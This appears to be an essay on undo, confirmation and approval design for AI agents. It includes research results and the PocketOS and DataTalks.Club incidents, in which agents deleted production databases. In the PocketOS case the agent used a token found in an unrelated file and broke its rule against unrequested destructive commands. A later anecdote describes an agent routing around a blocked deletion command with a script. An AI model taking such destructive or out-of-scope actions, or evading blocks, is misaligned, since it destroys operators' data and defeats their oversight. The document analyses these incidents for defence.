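If an agent books a flight and then a hotel but finds no rental car, it can cancel the hotel and then the flight. This only approximately restores the starting point, since the airline may keep a fee and another traveller may have missed the last seat while it was booked. Compensating actions like these cancellations can also fail, so they should be safe to repeat. Steps with no compensating action, such as sending the customer an itinerary, should come last.

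Undo is harder when several people share the data. Another commenter on Aza Raskin's article describes deleting someone else's text in a shared editor. If a third person has since typed in the same place, it isn't clear what undo should restore. Undo also conflicts with privacy when the user wants the data gone, though the tool can at least show when the deletion becomes final.

### Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

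If undo is better for some actions and confirmation for others, an agent's software needs to know which is which. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, label each of an agent's tools with one of four classes and attach a rule to each:

| Class | What the tool does | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Calculates from its inputs | Turn "next Friday" into a date | Skip it if the answer is known |
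| Read | Looks at data | Find calendar events | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Makes a change that can be corrected | Move an event | Read the current data first |
| Destructive | Makes a change that can't be taken back | Send an email, pay for an order | Propose it and wait for confirmation |

An action's consequences determine which of the last two classes it belongs to. Sending an email only adds an item to the mailbox, but it counts as destructive because the recipient may read it. With these labels, a program can replay an agent's actions and count the violations without a person or another model judging them.

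Kovalenko and Redchych tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 498 office tasks. The system prompt required it to confirm irreversible actions, yet it made 94 destructive calls without confirmation. The first version trained on similar tasks made none.

The habit of confirming destructive calls carried over badly to new tools. On 547 online-shopping tasks, which the training had not covered, the original model made 7 unconfirmed destructive calls and the first two trained versions made 37 and 24. Training had apparently tied the habit to the names of the office tools. Putting the labels into the tool descriptions and renaming some of the training tools only reduced the count from 24 to 19. Larger models may do better, but it seems safer for the software around the model to read the label and hold the call.

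This works only if the label is right. Someone might reasonably label `prisma migrate diff` a read, but the command emptied a production database in July 2026. The right label can also depend on the system that receives the call, since a deletion is a write if the system keeps the deleted data for two days and destructive if it doesn't.

### Holding outside effects until the end

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, combine undo with a late check. Their system, Cordon, treats an agent's whole task as a transaction:

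1. Changes to files go into a separate layer, as with `try`.
2. Messages and requests to outside services wait in a queue called the *outbox*.
3. Cordon records which results each later step used.
4. When the task is ready to finish, Cordon checks all of this together against its rules, then either applies the file changes and releases the outbox or discards both.

Checking the whole task can expose problems that approving one call at a time would miss. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarizes the log, and prepares a message to coworkers. Each step looks reasonable by itself, but the summary may reveal something about the key, and someone would notice this only by tracing the message back to the log.

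The researchers tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks, such as deleting large numbers of files or changing sensitive settings through an innocent-looking command. An unprotected agent caused the harmful effect in all 45. Simplified versions of existing defences, such as output filters and checks on individual calls, stopped 14, missed 26, and detected 5 only afterwards. Cordon stopped all 45, but the researchers designed the tasks around the risks it targets, so this result is weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar risks. Cordon didn't seem to hinder ordinary work. On a subset of one standard benchmark, the agent solved 90.0% of the tasks with Cordon and 87.5% without it. On another, it solved all the tasks both with and without Cordon.

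Discarding a failed step's file changes took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent could continue correctly in all 15 trials. Git's reset command left a median of 73 differences and failed every trial, because it ignores files that Git doesn't track. Deleting those files as well raised the number of successful trials to 12 of 15. The other three failed because Git doesn't restore all file permissions.

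Cordon can't undo an outside effect after releasing it, and it doesn't cover tools whose effects it can't observe. Some held actions need a person's approval, and someone who approves out of habit will release a harmful message from an outbox as easily as they would confirm it in a dialog. A held request also gets no response, which is the problem Ana's script had in a dry run.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

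PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental companies. On Friday, 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted its production database with one request to Railway, the company that hosted the database. The agent ran in Cursor, a code editor, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is the founder's account, written about 30 hours later.

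The agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of disk storage, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token for managing web addresses, but it also gave access to everything else in the account. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's API required no confirmation.

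When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later account of its reasons isn't reliable evidence of what led to the action. However, the agent's instructions clearly included a rule against destructive commands the user hadn't asked for, and the agent made the deletion request anyway.

Railway already let customers undo a volume deletion within 48 hours if they made it through its website, but deletions through the API were immediate. *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026) describes how another customer deleted the wrong production volume through the API on 13 April, eleven days earlier. A Railway employee confirmed in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the 48-hour window applied only to the website.

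The volume's backups disappeared from Crane's account along with the volume. He restored a three-month-old copy and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, which was a manual version of the replay stage in Brown and Patterson's method.

Railway then recovered the data. Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, and it was apparently complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab writes in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the customer has all their data back. Reports that recent data was lost, such as Techzine's, don't mention the recovery and seem to rely on Crane's first post.

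Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups "look unavailable" and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters. He doesn't say outright that the recovery used them. PocketOS was lucky, because its own undo had failed and it had no guarantee of another.

Crane had asked for a confirmation that an agent couldn't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. Railway instead extended its undo to deletions through the API, which now also take 48 hours to become final, and it delays the deletion of backups too. This suits an API because scripts also delete volumes, with nobody present to answer a question. Railway also promised to make it clearer how much access each token gives. Contrary to Crane's account, it already offered tokens limited to one project or environment, but Abdelwahab doesn't mention any limited to one kind of operation, such as managing web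 addresses.

The 48-hour undo window doesn't cover every kind of data loss. On 7 May, a customer replaced a production volume by accident (muckenhammer-create, 2026, *Production Data Loss*). According to the reply, the window applies if the customer deleted the old volume but not if they wiped it. Commands run inside the database don't start the window either. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad had deleted a set of tables with an SQL command, and a forum reply said Railway could do nothing without backups.

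Someone also has to notice the loss in time. Crane knew within minutes, but if a company deletes a volume on a Friday afternoon and nobody looks until Monday, it is too late to undo the deletion. Backups have the same weakness. *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected* (mycal2) describes a case in which every restored volume came up empty because the data was already gone when Railway made the oldest backup. Railway eventually rebuilt the records from the remains of the deleted data.

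Restoring a backup can itself destroy data. According to Railway's documentation, a restore removes all newer backups. Railway therefore shows the restore as a proposed change, waits for the user to approve it, and keeps the previous volume.

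## What AI agents show for approval, and what these practices imply for them

An AI agent that stops for approval may show the approver one line of command text or a list of limits for a whole day's work. The form largely determines which mistakes the approver could catch.

### Five kinds of approval request

The most basic approval request shows only the text of a command. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent with manual, semi-automatic and automatic levels of approval. Users can also save rules that match commands by pattern. The text shows exactly what will run, but little about the result. For example, `terraform destroy` looks the same whether it will remove a test server or a company's entire infrastructure.

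An agent that edits code can show a file diff. *AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser page that displays the proposed command, an explanation, the affected files and the diff. The user can approve some parts of the diff and send others back. Approving only part of the diff creates a version that the agent has never tested, so the tests need to run again.

A third form is a written plan. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes a framework that runs an assistant in the control room of the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator. Before starting, the assistant writes out every step, including which results each step needs from earlier ones. Operators can approve, edit or reject individual steps, and anything that changes the accelerator's controls needs a person's approval. The plan lists what the agent intends to do, but nobody has calculated how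 the accelerator will respond.

An agent can also show the finished product. *CLI-Anything* (Yang, Fan and Huang, 2026) gives agents commands for controlling desktop programs such as Blender and LibreOffice. The real program produces the preview, so the approver sees the actual page or image. Its tests also open the resulting file, because a program can report success without producing a usable file.

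The last form is a *bounded envelope*, a set of limits within which the agent may act without asking again. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) built one for a chemistry laboratory. Before a series of measurements, a researcher approves the objective, the instrument's settings, the number of injections (one per measurement) and the samples the agent may use.

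| What the approver sees | Example | Who or what produces it | Likely fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command text | OpenDev | The agent | Exact for the request, but no effects shown |
| File diff | AgentClick | A comparison of two versions | Exact for the files, but not for how the program will behave |
| Plan in words | Osprey | The agent | Depends on the agent |
| Rendered result | CLI-Anything | The real application | High for the file, but nothing about what happens after someone sends it |
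| Bounded envelope | Chemistry laboratory | Limits that software enforces | Exact for the limits, but the individual actions are still open |

### Measurements and claims

When the target system computes a preview, the reviewer sees a measurement of the change rather than the agent's claim about it. AgentClick's code page shows both on one screen, with a diff from the files and an explanation from the agent.

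Measurements can be wrong or incomplete, as the gaps in Terraform's plans and Azure's what-if show, but their errors are mostly independent of the agent's. If an agent mistakes a production database for a test copy, its explanation will probably repeat the mistake, but a program that looks up the database's address won't. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data had guessed that its action would affect only the staging environment, so any description it wrote beforehand would probably have repeated that guess.

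An agent's claims are still useful because a measurement of the changes can't show what the agent is trying to achieve. A plan with 40 deletions may be right for a clean-up but disastrous for an upgrade. The approver needs to see the claim and the measurement together, such as "remove one unused server" next to "0 to add, 0 to change, 40 to destroy".

The approval tool should also run the preview itself. If the agent runs it and pastes in the output, it could leave out lines, use the wrong folder or limit the plan to a few resources. The approver would again be relying on the agent's word, much as Bybit's signers relied on the page that requested their signatures.

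### Predictions from a language model

Many systems have no preview, and websites rarely offer a dry run of a "Submit" button. An agent also can't just try an action to see what happens, because, as *R-WoM* (2025) points out, many actions are irreversible or hard to undo. Researchers have therefore built *world models*, which predict what an agent would see after an action.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model that predicts the results of actions in seven kinds of environment, including web pages, phone apps and code. In one example, it has to work out from the array sizes in a Python script that the script will run out of memory, and then write the error message. The predictions in *DynaWeb* (2026) are closer to a diff, because its model first describes in words how a web page will change and then applies the description to the current page. Another language model wrote the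 training descriptions by comparing recorded pages from before and after real actions, so any mistakes it made became part of the training data.

*Web Agents with World Models* (2024) tested how well ordinary language models could predict the result of an action on a web page. Each model saw a page, the correct action and two similar-looking next pages, and had to choose the real one. The paper concluded that the models of the time couldn't predict the next page effectively. In another test, models had to pick the right action out of ten, and they did better when the researchers supplied each action's outcome. Accurate previews would therefore help models choose actions, if models could produce them.

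Models have become much better at predicting the outcomes of actions since 2024, partly through training aimed at this task. In *RLVR-World* (2025), one model proposes several actions, a trained world model predicts the outcome of each, another model scores the predictions, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. Agents did significantly better with a world model trained by reinforcement learning than with one trained only on examples. But a system that always picks the highest-scoring prediction will tend to pick ones that are too optimistic, which is how IBM's Learning Optimizer came to choose untested plans.

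Like a database's cost estimate, a learned prediction of an action's effects can be wrong, so the approver needs to know how often it is. Overall accuracy is a poor guide. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of which delete data. A model that always predicts "no data lost" is right 99% of the time and misses all ten deletions. The more useful figure is the model's recall, the share of harmful effects it correctly predicts, measured separately for each kind of action.

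The agent's software could collect this figure easily, since it receives the real outcome after every action and can compare it with the prediction, as `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` does for row counts. It should also measure how often every prediction in a plan is correct. If a model predicts each step correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all five steps of a plan right only 59% of the time.

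### How DataTalks.Club lost its database

DataTalks.Club runs free online courses in data engineering and related subjects. On 26 February 2026, an AI agent destroyed the system behind its course platform, including two and a half years of students' homework, projects and rankings. The founder, Alexey Grigorev, takes the blame. He described the loss under the name alexeyondata in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, and gave more details in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*.

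Grigorev was adding a second website to his Terraform setup. The agent, Claude Code, advised him to keep the two projects separate, but sharing some resources would save him perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also changed computers, and Terraform's state file, its record of what exists, was still on the old one. The rest took about an hour:

1. The agent ran a plan, which listed about a hundred new resources where Grigorev expected five or six. He had turned off permission prompts, so the agent started applying the plan while he was still taking this in. He stopped it partway.
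2. He told the agent to find and delete only the duplicates, and it began doing so with AWS's command-line tool.
3. Meanwhile, he copied an archive containing the old state file to the new computer and told the agent about it. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the current state file with the old one. He didn't notice.
4. The agent ran into trouble deleting the duplicates and announced that it would use `terraform destroy` instead. Terraform had created the resources, it explained, so this would be "cleaner and simpler". That sounded logical to Grigorev, and he let it run.

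Terraform destroys whatever its state file lists, and by then the file listed the production system. Deleting the database also deleted its automatic backups. Grigorev paid for a higher level of AWS support, and AWS found a copy that customers can't see and restored the database, including a table with 1,943,200 rows, 24 hours after the deletion.

| Step | What Grigorev had to go on | What a reviewed preview would have shown |
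|---|---|---|
| Applying with no state file | A plan he had no time to finish reading | About a hundred additions, which he recognised as wrong |
| Deleting duplicates one by one | The agent's report that it had found them | No plan exists for such commands, but the log of the interrupted run should list what Terraform had created |
| Unpacking the archive | Nothing | A file diff with a different state file in place of the current one |
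| Running the destroy command | The agent's reason | The production database, marked for destruction |

Before the archive arrived, the state file should have listed only the duplicates, so destroying them through Terraform would have been a sensible shortcut. Replacing the file changed what the command would do, but the command and the agent's reason for it looked the same.

Grigorev would have had to read the destroy plan carefully to catch the mistake. The duplicates came from the same configuration as the originals, so both would have had the same names in Terraform, and the total might not have looked odd. He could have told them apart by their identifiers and creation times. The plan should also have listed the database's backup settings, including whether AWS would delete the automatic backups, which Grigorev didn't know would happen. He had spotted the faulty plan in the first step,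 so he might well have caught this one. A policy gate against deleting databases would have blocked the deletion even if he had missed it.

Afterwards, Grigorev stopped the agent from running commands or writing files. It now generates a plan, which he reviews before running the commands himself. He also moved the state file to shared storage, turned on deletion protection and set up backups outside Terraform.

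### Four rules and three accidents

Engineering practice suggests four rules for an agent's approval requests. The agent should express changes as a desired state where possible and mark what is unknown. Approval should apply to exact content, and the agent's credentials should let it carry out only approved plans. The table applies each rule to three deletions from 2026.

| Rule | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS | Prisma reset (July) |
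|---|---|---|---|
| Desired state | Already in place, but nobody reviewed the plan | A plan would have listed the volume to be deleted | Already in place, but the comparison itself erased the data |
| Marked unknowns | No help | Would have exposed the guess about staging | No help |
| Approval of exact content | Would have blocked the command once the state file changed | No help, since the request was exact | No help, since the command was exact |
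| Restricted credentials | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it if no other token was in reach | Would have blocked it |

Some actions, such as sending an email or paying a refund, can't be described as a desired state and compared with the current one. For these, the best substitute for a diff is to show the exact message, or the exact amount and recipient.

Marking unknowns matters because an agent's guess looks just like a fact. Suppose an agent asks to email a report to a mailing list:

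```
To:          all-staff@example.com
Recipients:  unknown (the agent cannot read the list)
Attachment:  salaries-q3.xlsx
```

Without the middle line, an approver might assume the list has a dozen colleagues when it has 4,000 people. The approval software should look up such facts itself and write "unknown" when it can't. If the agent fills in the field, it may enter a guess, because it can't reliably distinguish its guesses from facts.

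Approval of exact content has to cover more than the command `terraform destroy`. If Grigorev had saved and approved a destroy plan for the duplicates, Terraform would not have run it after the state file changed, because the file's lineage would no longer have matched the plan's.

AgentClick seems weaker on this point. After the user approves an email, the agent itself sends it. The agent also learns how to use the review page from a file of written instructions. Nothing in the system Zhuang and colleagues describe forces the agent to ask first or to send the approved text. It would be safer for the review page to send the message.

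Restricted credentials would have stopped all three deletions. The agent gets a read-only login, which is normally enough to compute a plan. A separate program holds the password for making changes and runs only plans that match an approval, much as KedgeFlow's gateway does for single actions. It will still run a bad plan that someone has approved, so the other rules are needed too.

Giving the agent the same rights as its user is a weaker measure. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a research platform where an agent works under the user's identity and submits jobs with the user's token. Administrators can therefore trace each action to a person, and the agent can't exceed that person's privileges. But Grigorev had the right to delete his own database, so an agent with his rights could delete it too.

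In the interview, Grigorev argues that blocking dangerous commands isn't enough, citing a social media post about an agent that was forbidden to use a deletion command and wrote a Python script that did the same thing. He would rather give the agent no route to production. But he works alone, and he decided that separate AWS accounts and an approval pipeline would be too much trouble. He relies instead on deletion protection and independent backups, which is reasonable for someone who can now tolerate losing a day. A company with paying customers should probably make the extra effort.

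### Work that nobody can plan in full

Much of what agents do can't be planned in advance. An agent looking for a bug doesn't know which file to change until it has run the program. If it has to submit a new plan after every discovery, the reviewer may approve dozens of prompts out of habit.

A bounded envelope avoids this because the person approves limits once and the software checks each action against them. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, chemists prepared 28 small reactions, and the agent decided which to measure next. The longest stretch without a message from the researcher was 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 measurements and analysed 16 results.

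The software checked current conditions for every request, including whether the researcher had enabled the agent, whether the instrument was free and whether the sample was already in the queue. It refused or deferred 12 of 465 tool calls. The agent made one of these before the researcher had enabled it, then posted the request for the researcher to see. Most of the others were duplicates or conflicts over the instrument. None was an attempt to exceed the budget or use an unapproved method, so the experiment showed little about how well those limits would work.

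People bypassed one limit themselves. About 20 minutes after approving a budget of 20 injections, the researcher asked the agent to measure every sample and raised the limit to 30. The interface had no way to change an approved budget, so the new limit went directly into the database, outside the approval step. The campaign used exactly 20 injections that counted toward the limit, plus another 12 that didn't, 11 of them from before the researcher's approval. An envelope therefore needs a proper amendment process, and the approver needs to know what its totals include.

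The budget also affected how the agent worked. Liu and colleagues later tested different budgets by replaying the recorded data to the agent, which used Claude Opus 5. With a limited budget, it typically found the best reaction at about the seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. With enough budget for all 28 injections, it went through the samples in sequence and reached the best reaction at the 21st. That was a single run, but it suggests that a generous budget can make an agent less selective.

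Whoever approves an envelope should consider the worst outcome it permits. In the laboratory, that was mostly wasted samples and instrument time, although the checks didn't assess whether a reaction was dangerous. An agent allowed to issue 50 refunds of up to $100 each could at worst pay $5,000 to the wrong customers. If that is too much to lose, the limits are too wide, even if the agent usually does well. Each refund also needs a fresh check that the order exists and hasn't already been refunded.

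### How much review people can do

Envelopes also reduce the number of questions, which matters because reviewers already have more work than they can do carefully. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged, with the help of AI. They analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month, but review changed a good deal:

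| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 310 |
| People reviewing (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 150 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end. The number with no human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99, and the number with a written comment rose from about 39 to 65, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. Each reviewer apparently wrote about as many reviews with comments as before, and the extra pull requests mostly got a silent approval or no human review.

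The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is some evidence that the lighter review did no immediate harm. However, He and colleagues note that such measures miss defects and outages. The company may also have labelled safer changes as AI-written more often. The study covered one company with unlimited AI budgets, where developers chose when to start using the tools.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects from 224 organizations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI rather than how reviewers treat the code. Contributors the paper calls fleet operators had a review rate below 30%, down from about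 50% in early 2024.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers who review a lot of code, and warns that the load can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Some companies have abandoned human review. The paper quotes the software company StrongDM's instructions to its agents, which state that people must not review the code.

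If people can't review everything, a team needs to know where review helps most. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment on this question. Each time an agent proposed a tool call, the software randomly either ran it directly or sent it for review first. The reviewer was a stronger language model, not a person. It saw the conversation and the store's rules but couldn't query the database, and it could approve the call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer. Randomizing every call, rather than whole tasks, made it possible to estimate the effect of reviewing each kind of call.

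In simulated customer service, review made the small model GPT-5 nano more likely to succeed. The benefit was clear for cancelling orders and changing items but uncertain for changing payments. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing read-only calls had almost no effect on average, although reviewing look-ups of account details did help.

In simulated phone tasks, reviewing GPT-5 nano's time and calculation tools raised its score by 1.8 points (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 3.8). Reviewing only the tool that turns a date into a timestamp raised it by 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). The researchers looked at 49 groups of tools, so two or three would probably show a clear effect by chance even if review did nothing. They therefore recommend testing promising tools again in separate trials.

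A wrong timestamp can put a reminder on the wrong day, and the agent may not detect the error. Yet nobody would think to require approval for converting a date, because the conversion is harmless in itself. Kovalenko and Redchych sort actions by how destructive they are, which shows where a mistake would do the most damage but not where mistakes are common. The experiment measured whether tasks succeeded, so it doesn't show how much harm review prevents.

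A team could run the same experiment with human approvers. For low-risk actions, the agent would ask for approval on a random half and go ahead with the rest, and the team would compare the outcomes. Skipping approval at random would be reckless for deletions and payments, so it would be safer to test those by planting faulty requests in a test system.
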